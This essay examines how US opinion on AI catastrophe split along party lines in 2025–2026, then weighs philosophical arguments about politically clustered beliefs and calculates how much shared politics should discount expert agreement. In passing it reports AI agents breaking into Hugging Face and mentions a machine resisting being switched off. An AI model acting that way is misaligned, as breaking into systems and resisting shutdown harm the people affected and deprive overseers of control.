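| Concerned about AI ending humanity | YouGov | September 2026 | 61% (liberals) | 44% (conservatives) | 17 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| AI's risks are "very serious" | YouGov | September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |
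| AI is developing too fast | Fortune | October 2026 | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |

The gaps between the parties are larger on alarming questions than on mild ones, but the smallest gaps come from 2025 and the two largest from the autumn of 2026. The parties may have moved apart in the meantime, whatever the questions' tone.

The Annenberg survey helps to separate these explanations because the same people answered several questions in the same weeks. In June and July 2026, Democrats were 5 points more likely than Republicans to expect AI to be bad for the country, a gap that chance alone could produce in samples of that size. But they were 9 points more likely to expect harm to privacy, 16 points more likely to expect harm to jobs, and 21 points more likely to expect harm to the environment. Wording alone can therefore make the parties look nearly united or deeply divided. The gaps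 were largest on the environment and regulation, which the parties were fighting over long before ChatGPT.

In the same survey, the gap on whether AI would be bad for the country did not widen in the first half of 2026. It was 7 points in February and March and 5 points in the summer. It is harder to tell when the gap on extinction opened. Early in 2026, YouGov found that 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Some division may have existed before the autumn, but respondents could have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

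Two features of YouGov's questions probably make its September gaps look large. Its extinction question compares liberals with conservatives, but both parties also include moderates, so the gap between Democrats and Republicans is probably smaller. Its seriousness question counts only people who chose "very serious". If many Republicans chose the next answer down, the parties could be much closer on whether the risks are serious at all.

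A question that nearly everyone answers the same way leaves little room for a gap between the parties. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The parties were divided on other goals in the same poll, with Republicans placing more importance on competing with China and Democrats on limiting environmental harm.

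### What "concerned about extinction" means

The highest figure for fear of extinction comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, which found 73 percent of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. With that many people concerned, the fear can hardly be confined to one party. If Democrats, Republicans and independents were equally numerous, and 90 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of independents were concerned, 54 percent of Republicans would have to be concerned too.

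But the phrase "could potentially threaten" covers even small risks, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent can reasonably be concerned about it. In a June 2026 poll by the magazine The Argument, only about a quarter of voters thought extinction from AI was likely. The two results are compatible, since people can be concerned about an outcome they don't expect.

People who are concerned about AI may not be thinking of a rogue AI. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. A Democrat thinking of an AI-designed virus and a Republican thinking of a machine that resists being switched off would both count as concerned, but different evidence should change their minds.

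None of these questions quite measures whether people think catastrophe is likely enough to need action now. Quinnipiac came closer with a policy question, in which 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. But someone could support that because they worry about job losses or fraud rather than extinction.

### Whether people follow the White House

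The most popular explanation for the change is that people follow party cues, which are signals from political leaders about which view belongs to their side. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, embraced the AI industry, and later dismissed warnings of catastrophe. If voters follow these cues, Republicans should have become more comfortable with AI after that, and Democrats less.

The Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of company reputations, offers a fairly good test. Axios reports that OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. Anthropic was the exception, with a gap of 1 point. It had angered the administration earlier in 2026 by refusing to let the government use its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons.

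Anthropic and OpenAI sell similar products and both warn about the dangers of AI. If Republicans had come to like AI, or Democrats to dislike it, Anthropic should have a wide partisan gap too, but the parties rated it almost equally. Party cues explain the difference between the companies better, though that explanation would be stronger if Democrats liked Anthropic much more than Republicans did, since it was the company in open conflict with Trump. Many people may not have heard about the dispute. One exception is also limited evidence, because Anthropic differs from OpenAI in other ways that could affect its reputation.

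Pew's questions about confidence provide a second test, since it asked them both before and after the change of president.

| Not confident in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

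The reversal on government can be explained without assuming that people took cues from their party. A Democrat who trusted Joe Biden's officials to regulate AI has reason to trust Trump's less, because they are different officials with different policies. Views of the companies are better evidence of party cues, since the companies did not change hands. But several of them moved closer to the administration, and a Democrat could have reacted to that directly.

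Party cues explain the earlier changes less well. Democrats' worry about AI in daily life rose by 20 points between 2021 and 2025, and 15 of those points came by 2023, while a Democrat was president. ChatGPT is a likelier cause. Republicans' worry fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, which fits the party-cue explanation, although some of that fall could have happened before Trump took office.

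The theory predicts that conservatives should have become less afraid of extinction, but their figure fell by only 1 point, while the figure for liberals rose by 19. The theory could still hold if alarming news raised fear by 9 points on both sides, while party cues raised it by another 10 among liberals and lowered it by 10 among conservatives. But the figures fit equally well if there were no party cues and the news frightened liberals but not conservatives.

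Polling of independents gives some reason to prefer the first account. In YouGov's September poll, 45 percent of independents called AI's risks very serious, 8 points below Democrats but 16 points above Republicans. In April, Fox News (2026) found independents slightly more likely than Democrats to view AI unfavourably, by 64 percent to 61. If people without a party are nearly as worried as Democrats, then Republicans are the unusual group, and a reassuring president is one possible reason. This is only weak evidence, because independents also differ from partisans in age, education and interest in politics.

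Republican voters also heard Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley warn about AI while Trump was promoting it. That may be why conservatives' fear of extinction held steady instead of falling.

### Age, use of AI and the news

Young Americans lean left and have become much more wary of AI, so an age divide could look like a party divide. Pew found that the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 55 percent in 2026. Age mattered far more than party in whether people thought AI very risky for society. Eom and colleagues found that 57.4 percent of people aged 18 to 25 thought so, compared with 44.1 percent of those aged 65 and over.

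Age still has too weak an effect to produce the largest party gaps. In Annenberg's summer survey, 47 percent of people under 30 expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 30 percent of those over 65. If the share of people under 30 were 20 percentage points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, and the share over 65 were 20 points lower, the age difference would add 0.2 × 17, or 3.4 points, to the party gap. That could account for most of the 5-point gap on Annenberg's general question but hardly any of a 24-point gap, unless age matters much more when the question is about serious risks.

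Differences in the use of AI explain even less. Use is strongly related to opinion. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54 percent expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. But use barely differs by party. In Annenberg's survey, 33 percent of Democrats and 34 percent of Republicans were heavy users, and about a fifth of each had not used it at all.

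The relationship between use and fear also seems to reverse when the question is about extinction. In an earlier survey, YouGov found that 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of people who never used them. Regular users may find AI helpful and be more impressed by what it might become. The surveys were taken at different times, though, and people already fascinated by AI may have been the first to use it.

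News is the strongest alternative to party cues as an explanation, at least for the overall rise in fear. Tech Brew notes that worry rose among all groups between 2021 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and in September the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. That month CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

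News alone would not explain why liberals reacted more, but the two sides may have heard different news or believed different people. In Annenberg's summer survey, 81 percent of Democrats and 72 percent of Republicans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. In the focus groups earlier that summer, warnings from AI executives had persuaded liberals more than conservatives. The effects of news and party are hard to separate because politics affects both what people read and whom they trust.

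YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that worry rose in Britain after the warnings of September 2026. American party cues should matter less in Britain, so this supports the view that news drove much of the increase. But Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) report in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* that concern about AI in daily life is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed than in the United States.

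A better test would compare left-wing and right-wing voters in countries where the government changed hands at other times. If voters always become less worried about AI when their own party takes power, they are probably following their leaders. If left-wing voters become more worried everywhere, the cause is more likely to be something in left-wing politics, such as distrust of large companies.

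### Why a partisan public is not evidence about the risk

The new divide makes it easy for each side to dismiss the other. Sceptics can dismiss fear of extinction as just something liberals now believe, and worried people can say that conservatives are calm only because Trump is. Both explanations could be right about voters, but they aren't evidence about AI itself.

If Republicans would have stayed calm after Trump's reassurance whether or not AI was dangerous, their calm has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is not evidence about the danger either way. The same is true of the fear of Democrats who became afraid because Trump was not. The change of president in 2025 changed who had a political reason to worry without changing how AI systems behave.

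Voters who changed their minds because of the Hugging Face break-in had a better reason. But their alarm is not further evidence for an outsider who already knows about the break-in, because the voters are reacting to the same event.

Pew's figures show how unreliable such inferences can be. In 2023, Republicans were 13 points more worried about AI than Democrats, which an observer might have attributed to conservative suspicion of new technology, but the gap had closed by 2025.

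### How public politics could affect experts

The public's division could become a problem for expert judgment, even though it is not itself evidence. Experts read the same news as other voters and depend on universities, companies and governments that care about politics.

Conservatives are already rare among alignment researchers. If students come to see worry about AI as a liberal cause, conservatives who might have entered the field will have another reason to choose something else, and the field will become more politically homogeneous even if no one discriminates.

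Partisanship could also affect research funding. Eom and colleagues found that 54 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans supported federal funding for AI research. That gap is modest and concerns AI research in general, but if legislators came to see safety research as the other party's project, its budget could depend on who won elections. Researchers might then describe their work in terms of competition with China to please one party, or turn to private donors. Many of those donors have ties to effective altruism, so relying on them more would make researchers' judgments less independent.

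Researchers might withhold findings that could hurt their reputations. Someone at a mostly liberal university who found that a feared AI behaviour was rare might worry about seeming to side with Trump, while a Trump administration official who found that it was common might worry about seeming disloyal. If both kept quiet, each institution would appear more united than it was, and outsiders would give its agreement too much weight.

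These effects are plausible, but nobody has yet measured them. The main surveys of effective altruists, alignment researchers and AI researchers date from 2024 or earlier, before Trump returned to office and before liberals and conservatives had visibly divided over the risk of extinction. The recent party cues therefore cannot explain those results. Surveying the same people again about both politics and AI catastrophe would show whether experts' views have since shifted with their parties.

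## What it shows when unrelated beliefs cluster by politics

If a new survey found that experts' views of AI catastrophe correlated with their party, it would still be unclear how much this should count against those views. Philosophers have studied the same problem in ordinary political opinions, where the clusters are easier to see.

Suppose Maria believes that stricter gun control would save many lives and that higher taxes on the rich would do little economic harm. These issues are unrelated, or "orthogonal" in philosophers' terms, because a view about one gives no reason for any particular view about the other. Statistics on shootings, for example, don't show how investors respond to a tax. Yet someone who knows only Maria's opinion of taxes can make a fair guess at her opinion of gun control, and Econlib's *Holcombe, Sowell, and Tim Urban's Ladder* asks why that is.

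### The argument that partisans should lose confidence

Hrishikesh Joshi (2020), in *What are the chances you're right about everything?*, argues that Maria should be less sure of her political beliefs once she notices the pattern. His argument has five steps:

1. Many of the issues that divide the parties are unrelated to each other.
2. A partisan confidently holds her side's view on all or nearly all of them.
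3. This is justified only if her side is reliable on the disputed issues. The other side gives the opposite answers, so it would have to be worse than chance.
4. There is no good explanation of how a large group could be worse than chance on many unrelated issues.
5. So the partisan should moderate her views.

The evidence for step two includes a 2018 survey in which Simon Cullen asked 406 people online about nine issues, including guns, immigration, abortion and the minimum wage. Opinions on guns and immigration had a correlation of 0.385, ignoring the sign. If both had been yes-or-no questions with evenly split answers, about 69 percent of people would have been on the same side for both, compared with 50 percent by chance. Other surveys find weaker links. In Econlib's *Plus Noise* (2015), the economist Bryan Caplan calls it "almost fruitless" to predict one specific opinion from an unrelated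 one, giving guns and abortion as an example. Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban found that Americans' views on religious issues such as abortion are only loosely connected to their views on race and economics, except among the most educated and skilled white people, whose views on all three line up. Researchers tend to be highly educated, so this clustering may be a bigger problem among them than among most voters.

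The argument depends mostly on step three. Joshi compares politics with a difficult physics quiz. Physicists would mostly give the right answers, while everyone else would guess, and their guesses would scatter. On nine yes-or-no questions, a guesser gets four or five right on average and has only a 1 in 512 chance of getting them all wrong. But if Maria is right about all nine issues in Cullen's survey, anyone who takes the opposite side on all nine is wrong about every one, and ignorance can't explain why so many people would be.

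Michael Huemer had made the same point in *Why People Are Irrational about Politics* (2016). He accepts that one cluster could form because some people are good at finding the truth, so those who are right about guns would tend to be right about taxes too. But this would not produce a second cluster with the opposite answers, because people who are bad at finding the truth should have scattered opinions rather than being "systematically directed away from the truth". Huemer concludes that neither the liberal nor the conservative cluster is likely to be the true one.

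### Looking for an explanation of the other side's errors

A group can easily be wrong about many related things. An engineer with the wrong figure for the moon's gravity will miscalculate every part of a landing. To reject step four, Maria needs to identify a flaw in Tom's side that would cause errors about guns, taxes and everything else the parties dispute.

Joshi considers several possible explanations. Low intelligence should lead to guessing, and neither side is clearly more intelligent anyway. Conservatives are more sceptical of climate science, but they often agree with economists on economic policy more than liberals do. Neither side seems to reason better about politics. Econlib (2016) describes a study in which the people best with numbers read data on gun control more accurately than others only when the data supported their own side.

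Joshi finds Haidt's theory of moral foundations more promising. On this theory, liberals respond mainly to care and fairness, while conservatives give about as much weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity. If those last three concerns mislead people, they could lead conservatives into error on many issues. But a conservative can reply that liberals overlook real moral considerations, so Maria would first have to show that her own moral outlook is the better guide. He also doubts the questionnaire used to measure these concerns. It tests for a sense of sanctity partly by asking whether chastity is an important virtue, which would miss a liberal who regards nature as sacred.

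Maria could instead reject step one and say that a single principle, such as helping the worst off, connects all her opinions. Joshi answers that the principle settles very little without facts. Someone who cares most about the poor might still oppose a higher minimum wage because they believe it destroys jobs. If it takes five principles to connect the nine issues, Maria must explain why Tom's side is wrong about all five. Research by the psychologist Mark Brandt also gives some reason to doubt that one principle unites most people's views. *How we connect our political beliefs* (Grossmann, 2022) reports his finding that beliefs which go together in society need not fit together in an individual's mind.

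A simpler explanation is that people conform to their side. Hyrum and Verlan Lewis, discussing their book *The Myth of Left and Right*, say this is enough to account for the clusters. In *Ideology Isn't About Ideas (2)*, Huemer adds that people first choose a group that suits their personality and then find its arguments "more plausible". If this is right, Maria may have formed her view on taxes without thinking much about them.

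Joshi concludes that Maria should be less confident in her beliefs, but none of this is evidence that gun control fails or that taxes do harm. He compares her to someone who reads statistics on pet therapy and becomes convinced that it works. That person then learns that she was in an experiment, and that most participants who were primed in a certain way came to believe this, while most of the others did not. The statistics may be excellent, but she doesn't know whether she was primed, so she should be less sure.

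Joshi suggests that Maria lower her confidence, consider less extreme versions of her views, and look for the best evidence on Tom's side. He does not want her to switch sides on guns just to look balanced. His argument would not apply to a man who got a perfect mixture of left and right opinions by reading tea leaves, but that man would still not be rational.

### Whether being in a cluster is good news

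In *The Rational Partisan*, Brian Hedden argues that learning she is in a cluster should make Maria *more* confident that all her political beliefs are true. He first rejects both earlier definitions of unrelated issues. Joshi calls two issues unrelated if a position on one does not commit a person to any position on the other. Hedden objects that supporting public health care doesn't strictly commit anyone to supporting public education, though the two are clearly related.

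Huemer calls two beliefs unrelated if the truth of either one would not be evidence for or against the other. Hedden objects that the clusters themselves can create such evidence. Once Maria knows about the clusters, learning that she is right about taxes would suggest that her side is the well-informed one, and so that she is right about guns too. The two beliefs would then be related by Huemer's definition merely because people had clustered.

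Hedden offers two replacement definitions. Under the first, two issues are unrelated if taking a position on one puts no rational pressure on a person to take a particular position on the other. Under the second, beliefs are unrelated if they are statistically independent given only the evidence that bears directly on them, leaving aside evidence about who believes what. For example, Maria's views on guns and taxes are unrelated in this second sense if, having read the research on both, she would think her view of guns equally likely to be true whether or not she was right about taxes. Hedden doesn't choose between the definitions, and he grants for the sake of argument that the disputed issues are unrelated.

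He disputes step three instead. He points out that the parties agree on many things, for example that slavery should be illegal, so Tom's side is not unreliable in general. This reply is weak because Joshi's claim is only about the issues in dispute. A better reply from Hedden is that a group could be wrong about a whole list of issues by accident if its members all copied the same mistaken person.

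In his model, some people judge each issue for themselves and have the same better-than-even chance of being right, say 60 percent. Others copy all the opinions of a randomly chosen leader, who is no more reliable than anyone else. If the issues are guns and taxes, 36 percent of the independent thinkers will be right about both, 24 percent only about guns, 24 percent only about taxes, and 16 percent about neither. So independent thinkers cluster around the truth even when the issues are unrelated. With ten issues, only about 0.6 percent of them will get everything right, but every other particular set of answers will be less common. Any other clusters come from people copying leaders.

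Now suppose there are two clusters, Maria's and Tom's, and one of them consists of the independent thinkers who found the truth. If Maria cannot tell which, the chance that she is right about both issues is 50 percent, up from 36. But the chance that she is right about guns has fallen from 60 percent to 50. The first chance can rise while the second falls because her two beliefs are now either both right or both wrong.

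Hedden acknowledges that the cluster around the truth may be small and need not be either of the main parties, and his numbers suggest that it usually won't be. If only 6 in 1,000 independent thinkers are right about all ten issues, a cluster with a large share of the country must be mostly people who copied. If Maria's and Tom's clusters both formed by copying, each of her beliefs still has a 50 percent chance of being true, but they no longer have to be all true or all false.

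| What Maria assumes about the clusters | Chance she is right about guns | Chance she is right about both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She doesn't know about them | 60% | 36% |
| One of the two found the truth independently | 50% | 50% |
| Both copied their leaders | 50% | 25% |

Hedden's main result therefore depends on the assumption in the middle row, while the bottom row supports Joshi. In both rows she should be less confident about guns, which is more useful to know for someone deciding on a gun law.

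Maria may be able to tell the clusters apart, most obviously by looking at the research on guns and taxes, which the model leaves out and which could justify much more than 50 percent confidence. She can also ask herself how she formed her opinions, though people are poor judges of this. Hedden also suggests looking at how much people within each cluster disagree. If a cluster formed around the truth, many of its members should differ on an issue or two, whereas people who copied a leader should all give exactly the same answers. But he admits that imperfect copying would make this difference harder to see.

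### When it is reasonable to distrust someone across topics

In *Interthematic Polarization* (2024), Finnur Dellsén explains how unrelated beliefs could cluster even if everyone who holds them reasons well. Suppose Maria has made up her mind about guns but not about taxes. Tom, who disagrees with her about guns, tells her that higher taxes would do serious harm. Anna, who agrees with her about guns, says they would do little harm.

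Dellsén thinks Maria can reasonably give more weight to Anna's opinion. As far as Maria can tell, Tom is wrong about guns, so he must have reasoned badly or relied on misleading evidence. Someone who has done either on one subject is somewhat more likely to do it on another, because people tend to keep the same habits of thought and news sources.

The effect can be small. Suppose half of all people are right 80 percent of the time and the other half 60 percent, and Maria is certain about guns. Anna agrees with her on guns and Tom doesn't, which raises the chance that Anna belongs to the better half and lowers it for Tom. Maria should then give Anna a 71 percent chance of being right about taxes and Tom a 67 percent chance. Since they contradict each other, she should move from even odds to about 56 percent confidence in Anna's view.

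Dellsén accepts that the argument has limits. If Maria regards Tom as exactly her equal, and they both adopt the same level of confidence about guns in response to their disagreement, no disagreement remains for her to hold against him. Dellsén thinks this rarely happens. The argument is also weaker when a person's sources on the two subjects are unrelated. For example, Tom's mistake about guns hardly suggests that he is wrong about his own finances.

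Dellsén has two replies to Joshi. First, misleading sources would be enough to make Tom's side wrong about many things, without any strange psychological flaw. Second, Maria can trust her side without thinking it is always right, just as people rely on a weather forecaster who is right 90 percent of the time.

These replies weaken step four, but much of Joshi's conclusion still holds. If Maria's side has a 71 percent chance of being right on each of nine issues, and its errors are independent, the chance that it is right about all nine is about 5 percent. Joshi also accepts that both sides may be responding rationally to different evidence, which is why he tells partisans to read what the other side reads. Tom can also use Dellsén's argument, because he is as sure about guns as Maria is and so has the same reason to discount her views on taxes. A third person with no opinion on guns has no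 reason to favour either of them.

### How distrust alone can produce clusters

Weatherall and O'Connor's *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* uses computer simulations to find out what happens when a whole community behaves like this. The simulated people, or agents, have no ideology, no party and no wish to fit in. Each agent faces two unrelated choices, which could be about gun policy and tax policy. In each case, the old policy succeeds half the time. The new one is slightly better, but the agents know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse.

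Every agent starts with a random level of confidence in each new policy. In each round, agents who favour a new policy try it several times and report the results to everyone, while those who favour the old policy learn nothing new from using it. All the agents then update their beliefs. They fully accept their own results, but they trust another agent's report less the more their beliefs differ. The probability they give to the report being true is

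1 − *d* × *m* × (1 − *p*), or 0 if this is negative,

where *d* is the distance between the two agents' beliefs, *m* is the general level of mistrust, and *p* is how likely the result seemed beforehand. An agent works out what to believe if the report is true and what to believe if it is false, and takes an average weighted by those probabilities.

Suppose Maria is 90 percent confident in the new gun policy and Tom is 20 percent confident, but they nearly agree about the new tax policy, at 60 and 70 percent. Tom tries the tax policy and reports a result that Maria had thought 75 percent likely, and the level of mistrust is set at 2. If she considered only their views on taxes, the distance between them would be 0.1 and she would believe his result with 95 percent confidence. But she also counts their disagreement about guns, so the distance is √(0.7² + 0.1²), or about 0.71, and her confidence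 in the result is only about 65 percent. That is below her original 75 percent, so his evidence for the tax policy makes her less confident in the policy. In another version of the model, agents ignore reports from people whose beliefs are this far from their own.

With little or no mistrust, all the agents eventually agree, usually on the truth. As mistrust rises, they split into stable camps, and their views on the two policies become more strongly correlated than when agents judge trust separately for each issue. The same happened when Weatherall and O'Connor started with a population already divided over one issue and let it form opinions about another. Which opinion went with which camp varied randomly from run to run. At high mistrust, the agents can split into four camps, one for each combination of views.

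Mistrust also made the agents less accurate on average. Those who wrongly preferred an old policy stopped listening to the agents testing the new one, so they missed the evidence that would have corrected them.

If Maria's opinions formed in this way, she should not look for a deep connection between guns and taxes, because there may be none. She should also give little weight to her camp's agreement about taxes, since the camp might as easily have settled on the opposite view. Weatherall and O'Connor explain how honest people could end up wrong about several unrelated issues, an explanation Joshi thought was missing. But their explanation gives Maria no reason to think this happened only to Tom's side.

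Weatherall and O'Connor present the model as showing what could happen, and they agree that distrust can be useful when some people spread falsehoods. *Comment on Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, a LessWrong post that recreates a simpler version of the model in code, disputes their description of the agents' rule as reasonable. On this view, the agents go wrong because their trust doesn't match how trustworthy others are: they suspect their opponents of making up results when every agent reports honestly. That seems right, but in real disputes people rarely know how trustworthy their opponents are, and they often misjudge it. Weatherall and O'Connor cite a 2019 experiment by Joseph Marks and colleagues in which people were less willing to rely on someone with a good record at a task unrelated to politics if they thought that person's politics differed from theirs. Dellsén's argument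 would hardly justify that reluctance, because a person's record on a task is much better evidence of skill at it than their politics.

### Specialists who study one question

Suppose Maria learns that nearly all researchers on gun violence agree with her about guns, and that nearly all of them also favour higher taxes. Joshi's argument gives her little reason to doubt them, because it is stronger when more unrelated issues are involved. Joshi says that no special problem remains if a single principle underlies the disagreement. If the researchers are right about guns, their critics need only be wrong about guns, which one mistake could explain.

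The same is true of researchers who study AI catastrophe. They make several claims, including that AI will surpass people and that it will pursue goals of its own, but the claims are related. Field's survey found that experts' answers tended to follow from whether they saw AI as a tool or as an agent. A mistake about which it is could mislead an entire camp, as the wrong figure for the moon's gravity misled the engineer.

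Specialists may be unreliable even if Joshi's argument doesn't apply to them. In *Zetetic Intransigence and Democratic Participation* (2025), Joshi gives the example of medieval doctors looking for a cure for the plague, who could have done worse than chance while having good reason to trust each other. His broader argument in *Debunking Creedal Beliefs* is about beliefs that do a person almost no harm if they are wrong but that other people will judge them for. Many experts' opinions about AI catastrophe seem to fit that description. One researcher's forecast hardly affects whether a catastrophe happens, but colleagues may think less of someone who gives a number they disapprove of.

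Hedden's model reduces to the contrast between independent witnesses and people who repeat what one witness told them when it is applied to a single question. For a question about guns, the researchers' views on taxes are useful mainly as a clue to how they formed their views on guns. If researchers who favour higher taxes reach different conclusions about guns from those who don't, politics may be affecting the results. How much to discount their agreement would then depend on how likely their shared outlook was to mislead them all.

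Dellsén's argument applies weakly to specialists. A gun researcher probably gets her data on shootings and her opinions on taxes from different sources, so a mistake about taxes is little reason to doubt her evidence on guns, though it could suggest careless reasoning. A progressive who thinks a libertarian engineer is wrong about the minimum wage therefore has only a slight reason to doubt the engineer's account of how an AI system behaves, and even less after reading the engineer's experiments.

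Weatherall and O'Connor's model may be the most relevant to AI, because specialists often come from a wider community whose members already trust each other. Many effective altruists joined the movement to fight poverty and later came to see AI as a priority. If they accepted arguments about AI more readily from people who shared their views on charity, and outsiders accepted those arguments less readily, the two groups' views on AI could have diverged without any political motive. Agreement within each group would then be weaker evidence than it looks, though either group's views could still be right.

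People who doubt that AI is dangerous have less reason to study the danger, just as agents in the model don't test a new policy if they doubt that it is better. Most of the evidence will then come from people who are already worried. Sceptics who dismiss it because of who produced it may miss what would change their minds, as the mistaken agents did. But the agents' reports were always honest and unbiased. Sceptics have no such guarantee about research on AI risk, so they have reason to repeat the experiments themselves.

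## How far to discount agreement inside a politically uniform group

When ten AI experts with the same politics agree, an outsider needs to know how much to discount their agreement. A simple calculation gives a rough idea, though its numbers are only illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose each of ten experts says "danger" with a probability of 0.7 if AI catastrophe is a real danger and 0.3 if it is not. One warning has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3. If the experts' mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten say "danger" is 0.7¹⁰ (about 0.028) if the danger is real and 0.3¹⁰ (about 0.000006) if it is not. The likelihood ratio for the ten warnings together is about 4,800, enough to take someone from even odds to 99.98 percent confidence that the danger is real.

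### A small chance of a shared bias

Now suppose there is some chance, *c*, that shared politics fixes everyone's answer whatever the truth is. When this happens, all ten are as likely to say "danger" as "no danger". The likelihood ratio of ten warnings becomes

[(1 − *c*) × 0.7¹⁰ + *c* × 0.5] / [(1 − *c*) × 0.3¹⁰ + *c* × 0.5]

If *c* is 1 percent, the numerator is 0.99 × 0.02825 + 0.005 = 0.03297, and the denominator is 0.99 × 0.0000059 + 0.005 = 0.005006. The ratio falls from 4,800 to about 6.6. If *c* is 20 percent, they are 0.1226 and 0.1000, and the ratio is about 1.2. Ten warnings would then raise a reader's confidence from 50 percent to only 55 percent.

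A 1 percent chance matters this much because ten independent experts would almost never all make the same mistake. If there were no danger, they would all raise a false alarm about once in 170,000 cases, whereas politics would produce a unanimous false alarm once in 200. So if all ten raise a false alarm, politics is almost certainly the reason.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in several settings. In one, a laboratory tests whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy, and the test is wrong 30 percent of the time. But 1 percent of pots come from workshops whose methods make the test give a British result 90 percent of the time, wherever the workshop was. The first five British results in a row make a British origin more likely, but each one after that makes it less likely, because such a long run suggests that the pot came from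 one of those workshops.

Unanimous experts can likewise become less convincing as their number grows. With *c* at 1 percent, the ratio is about 23 for five warnings out of five, 6.6 for ten out of ten, and 1.2 for twenty out of twenty. Even if the danger is real, ten experts who are each right 70 percent of the time will all agree less than 3 percent of the time, so their unanimity suggests that something besides the evidence produced it. Gunn and colleagues point to a rule of the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. Unanimity is not suspicious on an easy question, where ten experts who are each right 99 percent of the time will all be right about 90 percent of the time.

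On a hard question, a few dissenters can therefore make a consensus more convincing. If politics fixes either all ten answers or none, a vote of nine to one proves that it fixed none, and the ratio is (0.7 / 0.3)⁸, or about 880. Real political pressure is rarely so complete. If there is a 20 percent chance that politics drives the answers, and each expert then still has a 10 percent chance of giving the unpopular one, the ratio is about 1.6 for a vote of ten to none and about 10 for a vote of eight to two.

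### Experts from two political groups

Suppose instead that the ten experts belong to two political groups of five. Each group independently has a 20 percent chance that politics fixes its members' answers, with either direction equally likely. For each group, the chance of five warnings is 0.8 × 0.7⁵ + 0.1 = 0.2345 if the danger is real and 0.8 × 0.3⁵ + 0.1 = 0.1019 if it is not, a ratio of 2.3. Because the groups are independent, their ratios multiply, so the ratio for all ten warnings is 2.3 × 2.3, or about 5.3.

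The result changes again if a reader knows which way each group's politics pushes. Say that politics can push one group only towards "danger" and the other only away from it. The group that leans towards "danger" provides little evidence:

(0.8 × 0.7⁵ + 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.3⁵ + 0.2) = 0.3345 / 0.2019 ≈ 1.66

In the group that leans away, politics could never have produced a warning, so all five must have judged for themselves:

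(0.8 × 0.7⁵) / (0.8 × 0.3⁵) ≈ 69

Together, the ten warnings have a ratio of 1.66 × 69, or about 115. Nearly all of this comes from the five people who gave a warning even though their politics discouraged it.

| How politics affects the ten experts | Likelihood ratio of ten warnings | Confidence, starting from even odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No effect | 4,800 | 99.98% |
| 20% chance for each expert separately, in either direction | 760 | 99.9% |
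| 1% chance of fixing all ten answers, in either direction | 6.6 | 87% |
| 20% chance of fixing all ten answers, in either direction | 1.2 | 55% |
| 20% chance of fixing all ten answers, only towards "danger" | 1.1 | 53% |
| 20% chance of fixing all ten answers, only away from "danger" | 4,800 | 99.98% |
| 20% chance in each of two groups, in either direction | 5.3 | 84% |
| 20% chance in each of two groups, in opposite directions | 115 | 99% |

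In the second row, each expert has a 20 percent chance of giving a fixed answer, as in the fourth row. But their biases are unconnected, so ten warnings are still strong evidence.

A reader rarely knows how closely experts' errors are connected. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, studied the extreme case, where someone knows how reliable each source is alone but nothing about how the sources are related. If there are two possible states of the world and two possible actions, the strategy with the best guaranteed result uses only one source. This strategy guards against the worst case, so it is too cautious for a reader who knows something about how the experts formed their views.

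The same problem arises when experts give numbers, such as a date or a percentage. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of estimates with correlated errors is worth only as much as a smaller set of independent ones. In the simplest case, where every pair of experts' errors has the same correlation *r*, *n* estimates are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, ten estimates are worth about 3.6 independent ones, and a thousand are worth just under five.

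### When shared politics deserves a discount

How far to discount the experts' agreement depends on the chance that politics decides their answers. That chance can be zero even if they all vote the same way. Ten astronomers who support the same party can be trusted as much as a mixed group on the distance to a star, because neither party has a view about it. Joshi worries about agreement across unrelated issues, which may be a sign of conformity but does not show how much politics affects the answer to a particular question.

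Politics can also distort experts' judgments without making them worthless. Suppose a political outlook makes experts so quick to warn that each has a 0.9 probability of saying "danger" if the danger is real and 0.8 if it is not. One warning is then only 1.125 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. But if the experts' remaining errors are independent, ten warnings are about 3.2 times as likely, and a larger group could provide strong evidence.

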